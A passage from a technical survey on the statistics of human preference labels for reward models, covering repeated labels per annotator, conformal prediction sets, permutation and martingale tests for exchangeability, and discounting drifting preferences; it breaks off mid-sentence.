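Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeated labels are enough to rank language models by average utility. They sample a person and a task, which together form a *context*, and then a pair of models. The person compares the two models on that task $d$ times. Each model has a utility between 0 and 1 for that person and task, and the first model wins with probability $\sigma(\beta L)$, where $L$ is its utility minus the second model's. The constant $\beta$ is known and the same for everyone, so $\beta L$ is the reward gap. Contexts are independent draws, and repeated labels are independent given the context. Aiyer and Shao assume nothing about how one person's utilities relate to another's.

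Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. Aiyer and Shao ask how large $d$ must be for a finite number of contexts to rank the models correctly with high probability. Adding more people cannot correct for a $d$ that is too small, because a finite $d$ leaves a bias that is the same in every sample.

The naive method fits the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood, clips it to $[-1, 1]$, and averages over contexts. If the true difference is 1, chance variation in the $d$ labels can lower the estimate but cannot raise it above 1. The share of wins varies by about $1/\sqrt d$, so the estimate is on average too low by an amount of the same order. To keep this bias below $\Delta$ for every population, $d$ must be at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$.

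Aiyer and Shao reduce this to the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$. For $\Delta = 0.01$, the two expressions are 10,000 and about 5, before constants. One of their methods counts the $w$ wins among a person's $d$ labels and estimates the reward gap by

$$H_w - H_{d-w}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

Here $H_k$ is the $k$-th harmonic number. For nine wins in ten, the estimate is 1.83, whereas maximum likelihood without limits gives $\log 9 = 2.20$. For ten wins in ten, the estimate is 2.93, whereas maximum likelihood without limits gives infinity.

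The method relies on a series for the reward gap. If A wins with probability $p$ and $q = 1-p$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{q} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - q^k}{k}.$$

Here $p^k$ is the probability that A wins the first $k$ comparisons, so we can estimate each term up to $k = d$ without knowing $p$. We go through a person's labels in order, adding $1/k$ for every $k at which all labels so far favour A and subtracting $1/k$ for every $k$ at which all so far favour B. The expected score is the series cut off after $d$ terms. The order of one person's labels carries no information, so we can average the score over all possible orders, which gives exactly $H_w - H_{d-w}$.

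Cutting off the series leaves a bias, but its size falls exponentially with $d$. If no gap exceeds $\beta$, the remaining terms shrink by at least a factor of $\sigma(\beta)$ with each additional label. For $\beta = 1$, Aiyer and Shao's bound on the bias falls from about 0.02 with ten labels to about 0.0005 with twenty. If some people have strong preferences, progress is much slower. For $\beta = 4$ the factor is 0.98, and the population with gaps of +2 and −4 gives these averages:

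| Labels per person | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 50 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harmonic estimate of the mean gap | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.03 | −0.005 | −0.11 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The method needs at least twelve labels per person to rank B first. The naive method does better here, with an average of −0.06 after ten labels, but the naive method's guarantee is weaker because it does much worse on some other populations.

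Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$. They construct two populations with opposite average gaps but the same first $d$ moments, so the two produce identical data when everyone gives $d$ labels. Finding such populations is equivalent to approximating $\log(p/(1-p))$ as closely as possible with a polynomial of degree $d$. The smallest average gap that $d$ labels are certain to reveal equals the approximation error, which shrinks no faster than about $\tanh(\beta/4)^d/d$. For $\beta = 4$, $\tanh(\beta/4)$ is 0.76, so this bound does not rule out methods with a much smaller bias than the harmonic estimate.

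A second label on the same pair doesn't improve this worst-case guarantee. Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ reverses the sign of $\log(p/(1-p))$, so the best approximation of degree two is a straight line. The harmonic estimates for two labels are also linear in the number of wins, at 1.5 for two wins, 0 for one and −1.5 for none, so their average is a multiple of A's lead in the vote. The variance correction of Shirali and colleagues does not contradict this, because it is an approximation for moderate disagreement, not a guarantee for every population.

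Few developers collect data of this kind. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and those votes were not repeated judgments of one pair on one task. Their most label-efficient method chooses at random how many labels to use from each person. It gives the rare long runs more weight to make up for the runs it cut short. A few people may still have to give up to the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ labels, but the average number stays bounded as $\Delta$ shrinks.

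In simulations with five models and differences in average utility as small as 0.002, this method used an average of 1 to 2.24 labels per context. Aiyer and Shao also built a population from Arena votes by sorting the prompts into 30 groups and fitting model scores within each group. As they moved from the observed mix of prompts towards one designed to defeat the naive method, the naive method needed many more repetitions, while the other three methods were hardly affected. All the labels came from the assumed model, so the experiments test the theorems but not whether people behave as the model requires.

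Repeated labels measure how consistently people choose. They measure how much people care only if consistency depends on caring in the same way for everyone, as it does when everyone has the same $\beta$. Under that assumption, a person who chooses B 98% of the time has a larger gap than one who chooses A 88% of the time. But the first person may just be more careful, and the second may care more and click hastily.

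Repeated labels are unnecessary for finding the better response if preferences are suitably distributed across the population. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) takes this approach and, according to Aiyer and Shao, assumes a form of symmetry in how people differ. For example, when gaps are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the response with the higher average reward also wins most single comparisons. The population with gaps of +2 and −4 violates this condition because its minority has a stronger preference than its majority.

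### Rankings of three, and mixtures without identities

Other researchers seem to say that repeated binary labels cannot reveal how people differ, or are not needed to do so. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that identifying how preferences vary between annotators requires rankings of three or more responses. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024).

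Chidambaram and colleagues assume a linear reward whose parameter $\eta$ varies between people. In their proof, half the population has parameter $\eta$ and the other half has $-\eta$. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, every pair of responses splits the votes evenly, whatever $\eta$ is. The proof therefore shows that binary labels cannot identify the distribution of parameters when each person gives only one label. If the reward gap between two responses is 2 for half the people and −2 for the rest, people who judge the pair twice agree with themselves 79% of the time. Indifferent people would do so 50% of the time, so the developer can tell the two populations apart.

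Under the same linear model, two binary labels per person are enough in principle, provided that the pairs vary sufficiently. With a single feature, a person's label on a pair that differs enormously in that feature shows which direction they prefer. Each person also labels a second pair, and the size of its difference varies from person to person. Among people who prefer the same direction, these second labels show how strength of preference is distributed. So rankings of three are not necessary, though Chidambaram and colleagues also suggest in their abstract that no finite number of binary labels per person is enough.

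Three options do help when each person answers only once. Suppose three responses have feature values −1, 0 and 1, and half the people have parameter 2 and half −2. All pairwise votes are tied, as they would be if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose the best of the three, the middle response gets 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometrics theorem that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of parameters, given enough variety in the options. The theorem relies on the linear reward to connect choices about different responses. Without that connection, one set of three responses gives only two independent choice shares, which are too few to determine how people differ.

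Their training algorithm, EM-DPO, does link several labels to each annotator. It calculates the probability that an annotator belongs to each type by multiplying the probabilities of all their labels under that type, much as an earlier example inferred the instruction sheet in use from seven wins in ten. The multiplication is valid only if a person's labels are independent given their type.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) separates people's preferences without records of who made each comparison. In its example, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. A model with two annotators, each following the Bradley–Terry rule, recovered both sets of preferences.

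This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because the model imposes strong restrictions across pairs. A single pair gives one probability, but a mixture of two rewards on that pair has three unknowns (two reward gaps and a population share). Five responses give ten pairwise probabilities and only nine unknowns, so the data can constrain the mixture. Having more probabilities than unknowns does not guarantee that the data identify the mixture, because an even split between $\eta$ and $-\eta$ produces ties on every pair, however many responses there are. The coffee example avoids that symmetry because its two annotators supply 40% and 60% of the labels.

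The mixture model must also assume the right number and form of groups, and a developer may be unable to test that assumption with anonymous labels. Dumoulin and colleagues had to know in advance that there were two groups, and the same approach failed in their larger experiment with a language model and simulated annotators who preferred short or long sentences. They suggest recording annotator identities where possible.

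### Independence between people and within one person

When each person gives $d$ labels, each person's full set of labels must be an independent draw from the pool. The labels within a set can be strongly correlated, and that correlation is the evidence about how people differ. If all the annotators follow the same instruction sheet, the developer learns only how people differ under those instructions.

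Each person's labels must also be independent given that person. The most obvious way this could fail is through memory, since someone who sees the same pair again may repeat their first answer. If everyone in the population with gaps of +2 and −4 repeated their first answer, the later labels would add no information. Each person would have either $d$ wins or none, and the harmonic estimate would average $0.071 \times H_d$. This is positive for every $d$, so the developer would rank A first however many labels each person gave.

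The developer cannot detect this problem from the labels on one pair, because a person who keeps repeating their first answer gives the same labels as someone whose probability of choosing A was 0 or 1 from the start. The developer therefore has to prevent the problem when collecting the data. In a comparison of two language models, annotators can judge new responses from the same models each time. If the responses must stay the same, the developer can hide a repeated pair among many others and vary the delay before it returns. If people agree with themselves less often after longer delays, at least part of their consistency comes from memory or a passing mood.

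## Guarantees that need exchangeability alone: conformal prediction and permutation tests

Predicting the next label with a known error rate requires much less than learning how people differ, which takes repeated labels and a model that connects choices to rewards. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, turns the output of any reward model into a set of plausible labels. If the comparisons are exchangeable, the set contains the actual label with at least the probability the developer chose.

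### Split conformal prediction for a reward model

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with *split* conformal prediction, in which the developer uses some comparisons to fit a model and others to calibrate it. For a reward model the procedure is:

1. Fit a reward function $\hat r$ to the training comparisons.
2. Give each of the $n$ calibration comparisons a score that measures how badly $\hat r$ predicted its label. A natural choice is one minus the predicted probability of the observed label, $S_i = 1 - \sigma(s_i\,\Delta_{\hat r}(X_i))$.
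3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. If $k$ exceeds $n$, set $\hat q = \infty$.
4. For a new pair, return every label whose score would be at most $\hat q$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration comparisons and the developer wants 90% coverage, so $k = 90$. If the 90th smallest score, $\hat q$, is 0.7, the set includes every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. When the reward model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, the set contains both labels, but at 80% it contains only the label that favours A. The set can be empty only if $\hat q$ is below 0.5, which can happen only if the reward model predicted at least 90 of the 99 calibration labels correctly.

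### The rank of the new score

Let $S_{100}$ be the score of the new comparison with its actual label, which the developer hasn't seen yet. The set contains that label exactly when $S_{100} \le \hat q$.

Once $\hat r$ is fixed, each score depends only on its own comparison, so if the 100 comparisons are exchangeable, their scores are too. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Then $S_{100}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most $\hat q$, the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores, exactly when its rank among all 100 is at most 90. The probability of this is 90/100, and in general

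$$P(\text{the set contains } Y_{n+1}) = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only raise the probability.

The proof never multiplies probabilities, so it doesn't need independence. It also doesn't refer to a latent state, so it doesn't need de Finetti's theorem, and the 100 comparisons can be a closed batch. The result holds exactly for 99 calibration comparisons, without taking a limit as $n$ grows. It holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false or the reward model is poor. A poor reward model still has 90% coverage, but more of its sets contain both labels.

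The developer must not fit $\hat r$ to the calibration comparisons. Otherwise their scores would tend to be lower than the score of a new comparison, and $\hat q$ would be too small. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes more generally that transforming some records differently from others can destroy exchangeability.

### What the 90% averages over

The 90% probability is an average over both calibration sets and new comparisons, so coverage with any one calibration set can be higher or lower. If the comparisons are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, coverage across calibration sets of 99 comparisons follows a beta distribution with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03. It falls below 85% for about 6% of these sets. With 9,999 calibration comparisons, the standard deviation is 0.003.

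Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone doesn't ensure this concentration around 90%. Suppose a developer shuffles a fixed file of 100 comparisons, calibrates on 99 and predicts the last label. The other 99 determine which record is left, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%, though it averages 90% over all shuffles.

If the comparisons belong to an infinite exchangeable sequence, they are i.i.d. given the realized state. The proof then applies within each state, so coverage averages at least 90% over calibration sets from the state that produced the data. The beta distribution also describes how coverage varies within that state. The developer doesn't have to know the state or the mixing measure.

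Coverage can still differ between kinds of prompt. If 80% of prompts are about cooking and 20% about code, 95% coverage on cooking and 70% on code gives 90% overall. The developer can correct this by calibrating each subject separately. Each subject then needs at least nine calibration comparisons, because with fewer every set contains both labels. The guarantee can't usefully be extended to every individual pair. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each input, whatever the distribution, must include each possible label at least 90% of the time.

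### Calibration and deployment in different states

In the earlier example, A wins the pair with probability 0.7 under one instruction sheet and 0.4 under the other. Suppose the developer calibrates on a large wave under the first sheet, with a reward model that correctly predicts 0.7. A label for A then scores 0.3 and a label for B scores 0.7. For 90% coverage, the set must contain both labels, so it is correct under any instructions but gives the developer no information. For 65% coverage, the set contains only A, which is correct 70% of the time under the first sheet but only 40% of the time under the second.

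Coverage can't fall by more than the *total variation distance* between the two states, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. In this example the distance is 0.3, and coverage falls by exactly that much.

Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, allow every comparison to have a different distribution. The developer gives calibration comparison $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, for example a larger weight for a more recent comparison, and gives the new comparison weight 1. Dividing by the total gives $\tilde w_i = w_i/(1 + w_1 + \dots + w_n)$. The threshold $\hat q$ is now the value at which the weights of the scores up to it reach $1-\alpha$, with the new comparison's weight placed at infinity. Coverage is then at least

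$$1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all $n+1$ scores and their joint distribution after swapping score $i$ with the new one. Under exchangeability every $d_i$ is zero.

To prove the bound, we pick one of the $n+1$ positions at random according to the weights and swap its score with the new one. If the set misses the new label, the score now at that position must lie above the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of the swapped list. In any list, the positions above that quantile have total weight at most $\alpha$, so the chance of picking one would be at most $\alpha$ if the swap did not change the joint distribution. Swapping score $i$ changes the probability of any event by at most $d_i$, and averaging over the positions gives the bound.

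Suppose the probability of preferring the longer response rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over the year and stays at 0.7 in January. For independent comparisons, $d_i$ is at most $2t_i - t_i^2$, where $t_i$ is the distance between the distributions of comparison $i$ and the new one. With many labels, weighted equally over the whole year, the bound reduces a 90% guarantee to about 55%. If the developer uses only December's labels, the guarantee is about 87%.

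The bound is conservative here. The average distribution over the year differs from January's by only 0.2, so coverage with a large calibration set would be at least about 70%. To calculate either number, the developer also has to know how fast preferences change, and can't learn from the calibration scores what will happen in January.

If the mix of pairs changes after calibration but people judge any given pair as before, a 2019 method by Tibshirani and colleagues can restore coverage. It weights each calibration comparison by the ratio of its pair's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. For text, this ratio is usually unknown and has to be estimated with another model.

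### Several comparisons per annotator

When each annotator labels many pairs, a comparison from a new annotator is not exchangeable with the calibration comparisons, because the calibration comparisons resemble one another more than they resemble the new one. But the annotators themselves are exchangeable if the developer recruited everyone in the same way.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, use this by picking one observation at random from each group. With 40 annotators, that leaves 40 calibration comparisons, and the usual proof covers the first label of a 41st annotator. But this method discards most of the data, and the result depends on which comparisons the developer picked. They therefore also repeat the selection many times and average the p-values. An average of valid p-values need not be valid, but twice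 the average is, so the more stable result comes with larger prediction sets.

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses all the comparisons at once. With $K$ annotators, each has total weight $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among that person's scores, so an annotator with 1,000 comparisons has the same total weight as one with ten. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ is placed at infinity to represent the new annotator. The threshold is the smallest value at which the cumulative weight reaches $1-\alpha$.

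For 40 annotators with 250 comparisons each and 90% coverage, the threshold is the 9,225th smallest of the 10,000 scores, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 9,001st. With fewer than nine annotators, the weight at infinity exceeds 10%, so every prediction set contains both labels. The seven students who judged pairs of stories in the earlier study therefore could not support a useful 90% guarantee for an eighth student, however many pairs they judged.

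If the next comparison comes from an annotator already in the data, the developer can calibrate on that annotator's own labels, provided they are exchangeable and there are at least nine.

Lee, Barber and Willett also show how to get a stronger guarantee from repeated labels on the same input. Let $e(X)$ be the probability that the set for pair $X$ misses the label. Ordinary coverage of 90% limits the average of $e(X)$ to 0.1, which allows the set to miss half or more of the labels on up to 20% of pairs. Their method limits the average of $e(X)^2$ to 0.01, which lowers that share to at most 4%. The sets can be considerably larger if the reward model fits poorly.

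### Prediction sets for preference labels and ratings

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, tested split conformal prediction on human comparisons from HelpSteer2. They trained a half-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimization and by their own variant of it, calibrated the prediction sets on 500 pairs, and tested them on 1,200 others. Over three training runs, the sets contained the human label an average of 89.0% of the time for their variant and 88.3% for the standard method, against a target of 90%. These shortfalls are consistent with chance, since coverage in a single run of this size has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

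The sets had an average size of 1.66, so about two-thirds of them contained both labels. Because a set with both labels can't be wrong, all the errors, 11% of pairs for their variant, fell on the third of pairs with a single label. Those labels were wrong about one time in three, so a developer who reads a one-label set as "90% certain" would be badly mistaken. The underlying model predicted only 60% of the labels correctly, and conformal prediction cannot make it more accurate.

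They also convert prediction sets for labels into sets of plausible rewards. Suppose the label sets miss at most 4% of labels and the developer accepts a 30% error rate for the rewards. By Markov's inequality, the set for a new pair then misses the label with probability above $0.04/0.30 \approx 0.13$ in at most 30% of cases. If the set contains only the label that favours A, the developer concludes that A wins at least 87% of the time, which is a reward gap of at least 1.87. The theorem for this conclusion assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the labels are independent given the pairs and their rewards, whereas covering the next label requires only exchangeability.

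*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to numerical ratings. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating, and calibration on a held-out fifth of the training data determines how many of the intervals between quantiles to combine. The paper proposes giving responses with wide combined intervals less influence during reinforcement learning. On the half of the test data with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54% of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer and 79% on UltraFeedback, compared with 53% and 77% for the best competing method. These figures measure how well interval width identifies reliable predictions, not how often the intervals contain the rating.

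Pan and colleagues' experiments cover only offline prediction. In the proposed use, a language model trained with the reward model writes new responses, which are not exchangeable with the calibration data. They acknowledge that severe shift during training may make the intervals unreliable. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), a related proposal, uses conformal uncertainty about answers to weight the training loss.

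Prediction sets for language models that act as judges can also reach their coverage target but be too large to be useful. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used the scores of four judges on four criteria to build sets of plausible human ratings for summaries. The sets reached the 90% coverage target for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but those for fluency and consistency contained between 4.5 and 5 ratings on average, close to the maximum. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared nine conformal methods and found that average coverage approached 90% only as the calibration set grew.

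### Permutation tests for drift and order effects

A developer can check some violations of exchangeability with a permutation test. Choose a statistic $T$ that would be large under the suspected violation, compute it for the labels in their original order, and compute it again for $M$ random reorderings. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reorderings with } T \text{ at least as large as in the data}}{1 + M}.$$

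If the labels are exchangeable, the original order is like another random order. Its statistic is then equally likely to have any rank among the $M+1$ statistics, apart from ties, so $p$ is at most 0.05 with probability at most 5%. The proof of coverage used the same argument, with comparisons in place of orders.

To look for drift, the developer can compare the first and second halves of the data. In the year when taste for long responses rose, a sample of 200 labels would typically contain about 40 choices of the long response in the first half and 60 in the second. A difference at least this large, in either direction, occurs in about 0.7% of reorderings.

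For the workforce with a changing mood, the two halves look similar on average, but neighbouring labels agree 56.4% of the time, or in about 563 of the 999 neighbouring pairs in 1,000 labels. Randomly reordering the labels reduces this count to about 499, with a standard deviation of 16, so a test that counts agreements will almost certainly detect the mood.

The developer has to choose reorderings that match the question. If Ann labels the first 500 comparisons and Bob the rest, a difference between the halves may only mean that Ann and Bob disagree. Reordering labels only within each person's work removes this explanation and tests whether either person's labels changed over time. A small p-value still doesn't identify the cause, which could be fatigue, revised instructions or a change in the prompts.

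### Monitoring labels as they arrive

A permutation test is for a dataset of fixed size, and repeating it every day would eventually produce a false alarm. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews tests that a developer can apply after every new comparison. These tests use *conformal test martingales*, which work like bets against exchangeability.

Each new comparison has a p-value equal to the share of scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its score, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, even if the comparisons depend on one another. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new p-value at odds that are fair under exchangeability. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the developer can stop and raise an alarm whenever it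 does.

For example, the gambler might multiply the capital by 1.2 if the p-value is below one half and by 0.8 otherwise. Suppose the vendor revises the instructions after thousands of comparisons, and the reward model's predictions get worse, so 60% of p-values fall below one half. The logarithm of the capital then grows by about 0.02 per comparison on average. Starting from 1, the capital would typically reach 20 after about 150 comparisons. If the gambler had lost much of the capital before the change, the alarm would take longer. Vovk therefore also describes versions that can restart and limit how often false alarms occur.

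*Testing exchangeability* (2021) considers a gambler who sees the binary labels themselves and whose bets must not gain on average under any exchangeable distribution. It proves that these bets can't gain on average under any other binary process either, even one where the probability of a label changes at every step. The gambler's capital can therefore never rise, so it can't provide evidence against exchangeability. Conformal martingales avoid this problem because the gambler sees only the p-values, which contain less information than the labels.

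The paper's own solution keeps the labels but uses a statistic that is not a martingale. It divides the probability of the data under a mixture of Markov chains by the highest probability that any i.i.d. model gives them. If the labels are i.i.d. with probability $\theta$, this ratio is never larger than the ratio with the true $\theta$ in the denominator, and that second ratio is a fair bet. The paper's ratio therefore rarely becomes large for i.i.d. labels, but it grows when neighbouring labels depend on each other, as they do under a changing mood.

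### A shared state leaves no trace in one sequence

None of these tests can detect the unknown instruction sheet, because reordering the labels doesn't change their joint distribution. A valid test of exchangeability therefore raises an alarm no more often than it would for i.i.d. labels.

No other test can do better. Suppose a test wrongly rejects i.i.d. labels with probability at most $\delta$, whatever their distribution $Q$. If the labels instead share a state drawn from a mixing measure $\mu$, de Finetti's representation gives

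$$P_\mu(\text{reject}) = \int P_Q(\text{reject})\,\mu(dQ) \le \delta.$$

The test detects the shared state no more often than it raises false alarms, even if it examines the whole infinite sequence.

The argument assumes that the analyst doesn't know the probability in advance. If someone claims the labels are i.i.d. with probability 0.55, 700 wins in 1,000 refute the claim. The argument also doesn't cover closed batches that are exchangeable but not a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. Suppose an interface forces exactly 500 of 1,000 labels to favour A, in random order. I.i.d. labels would produce exactly 500 with probability at most 2.5%, so an analyst who suspected such a quota beforehand could test for it.

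Several independent waves can reveal the shared state. If the developer tosses a new coin for each wave and two tosses differ, A wins about 700 of 1,000 comparisons in one wave and about 400 in the other, a difference of about 14 standard errors. A permutation test can compare the waves by randomly reassigning labels between them, which would leave the distribution of the data unchanged if all waves had the same state.

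The chance of seeing a difference depends mainly on the number of waves. With two waves, the coin assigns both the same sheet half the time, and then no number of labels per wave can show a difference. With five waves, both sheets appear with probability 94%. The waves should also run at the same time, with annotators assigned to them at random. Otherwise the developer can't separate the effect of the instructions from a change in preferences between waves or a difference in who was recruited.

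Anything all the waves have in common still cannot be detected, by the same argument applied to waves instead of labels. If one vendor trains every group of annotators, the developer would have to collect labels through other vendors to see how that training affects the annotators' choices.

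## Stationary, drifting and influenced preferences

A permutation test can show that preferences changed during labelling, but the developer still has to decide how much to rely on the old labels. If preferences fluctuate around a fixed long-run pattern, old labels remain useful, though each one provides less information. If preferences drift, old labels become misleading. If the trained model changes what people prefer, labels collected before its release can't show what people will prefer afterwards.

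### Long-run averages without a rate

Suppose the comparisons are stationary, and let $f$ be a function of a comparison with a finite mean, such as the label or the loss of a given reward function. By the ergodic theorem, with probability one,

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n f(Z_i) \to E[f(Z_1) \mid \mathcal I],$$

where $\mathcal I$ stands for everything about the sequence that stays the same when we start it later. The limit can be random. Under the unknown instruction sheet, for example, A's share of the wins tends to 0.7 or to 0.4. A stationary sequence is *ergodic* if every event that does not depend on the starting time has probability 0 or 1, and the limit is then the ordinary mean $E[f(Z_1)]$.

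The ergodic decomposition, which Shalizi and Kontorovich trace to von Neumann, extends de Finetti's theorem to stationary data. Every stationary sequence is a mixture of ergodic ones, and each dataset comes from a single component of the mixture. De Finetti's theorem is the special case in which the data are exchangeable and the ergodic components are i.i.d.

The ergodic theorem doesn't limit how long the average takes to settle. Suppose the workforce's state switches between 0.7 and 0.4 with some fixed probability after each label. However small that probability is, the sequence is ergodic and A's share of wins tends to 0.55. But if the switching probability is one in a million, a file of 10,000 labels has a 99% chance of containing no switch, in which case A's share will be close to 0.7 or 0.4. For any sample size there is a switching probability low enough to cause this, so no error bound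 can cover all ergodic processes.

### A state that switches every thousand labels

Now let the state switch with probability 0.001 after each label, and let both states be equally likely at the start. Two labels that are $k$ steps apart have covariance $0.0225 \times 0.998^k$, because the correlation between the states shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2 \times 0.001$ at each step. Adding up the covariances gives

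$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac1n\left[0.2475 + 2 \times 0.0225 \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1 - \frac kn\Big)0.998^k\right].$$

For 10,000 labels the bracketed term is 21.6, which is 87 times the variance of one label, so the labels give about the same precision as 115 independent ones. The standard error is 0.046, whereas the formula for independent labels gives 0.005. The file contains about ten switches, so it is roughly like ten independent draws of a state with standard deviation 0.15, which would give a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.047.

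If the state never changes, the earlier limit of 11 applies:

| Labels collected | Effective size if the state switches | Effective size if the state never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 115 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10,900 | 11 |

With 100 labels the two cases are almost the same, because the state rarely switches in so short a file.

But the developer may need the current probability rather than the long-run average of 0.55. The next annotator will choose A with probability 0.7 or 0.4, and the average of the latest 100 labels is a much better predictor of that choice than the average of all 10,000. Its standard error as an estimate of the current probability is about 0.05, and the chance of a switch within those 100 labels is only about 9%.

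### Mixing and independent blocks

To get an error bound for finite samples, one needs a limit on how fast dependence fades. The most common condition uses the coefficient

$$\beta(k) = E\Big[\sup_B \big( P(B \mid \text{the past}) - P(B) \big)\Big],$$

where $B$ ranges over all events that concern comparisons at least $k$ steps in the future. It measures how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of such events. A stationary sequence is *β-mixing* if $\beta(k)$ tends to zero. For the switching state, $\beta(k)$ is at most $0.998^k/2$.

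Bin Yu's blocking argument, as Shalizi and Kontorovich present it, turns a theorem about i.i.d. data into one about β-mixing data. It divides the sequence into $2m$ blocks of length $a$ and keeps every other block, so that $a$ comparisons separate each kept block from the next. The probability of any event that depends only on the kept blocks differs by at most $(m-1)\beta(a)$ from what it would be if those blocks were independent. The i.i.d. theorem then applies to the $m$ kept blocks, with this amount added to the probability of failure. The same argument works for the discarded blocks.

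Blocking greatly reduces the effective sample size. With 10,000 labels from the switching state, two blocks of 2,500 add about 0.003 to the failure probability, but five blocks of 1,000 add up to 0.27, so the argument yields only about two independent observations. A million labels yield 100 blocks of 5,000, with an added failure probability of about 0.002. This is far fewer than the 10,900 independent labels in the table, partly because a bound such as Hoeffding's allows a block's average to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, although the average's standard deviation is only about 0.06. Unlike the variance calculation, which covers a single average, blocking covers the largest error over a whole class of reward functions.

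A mixture of β-mixing sequences need not be β-mixing. Shalizi and Kontorovich give the example of a sequence that is either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. Each component has $\beta(k) = 0$, but in the mixture a single term determines all the others. If the components have probabilities $\pi_i$, then $\beta(k)$ tends to

$$\sum_i \pi_i (1 - \pi_i),$$

which is ½ for two equally likely instruction sheets. It is 1, the largest possible value, when the mixing measure is continuous. Blocking fails for the mixture, because blocks from the same wave share a state however far apart they are. It still works within each component, and by the mixture theorem of Shalizi and Kontorovich the resulting bound carries over to the long-run average of the component that produced the data.

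The developer needs a single bound on $\beta(k)$ that holds for every component to do this, and cannot get it from one file. If a file of 10,000 labels shows no visible switch, the state may never change, or it may change every million labels.

### How much weight old labels should get

Stationarity rules out a lasting trend. To allow for one, statisticians use a *time-varying Bradley–Terry model*, in which the reward depends on the time $t$ of the judgment:

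$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid X_i, t_i) = \sigma\big(r(x_i, a_i, t_i) - r(x_i, b_i, t_i)\big).$$

The developer usually wants the reward at the present time $T$, and old labels are evidence about it only if preferences have not moved far. Consider again the year in which the probability of preferring the longer response rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.7, and suppose the developer collected 10,000 labels at an even pace. Averaging only the most recent labels gives these errors in estimating the final 0.7:

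| Labels used | Error from staleness | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Last 640 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| All 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.005 | 0.200 |

The best number of labels to use is about 640. As the number of labels collected in the same year, $n$, increases, the best number to use grows only in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, and the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the error therefore requires collecting eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many when preferences are fixed.

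Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, discount old labels gradually instead of dropping them. In the reward-model form of their method, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\big(s_i\, \Delta_r(X_i)\big), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where $r$ is now the reward at time $T$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. Son and colleagues apply the same weights to direct preference optimization and call the result NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO.

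Their theory assumes a linear reward, a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, and a known limit $B_T$ on the total drift:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta^\star_{t+1} - \theta^\star_t\| \le B_T,$$

where $\theta^\star_t$ is the true parameter at time $t$. This *variation budget* allows one sudden change or many small ones. The error bound has a learning term, which comes from label noise, and a tracking term, which comes from drift. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the learning term larger and the tracking term smaller. With $d$ features, Son and colleagues set

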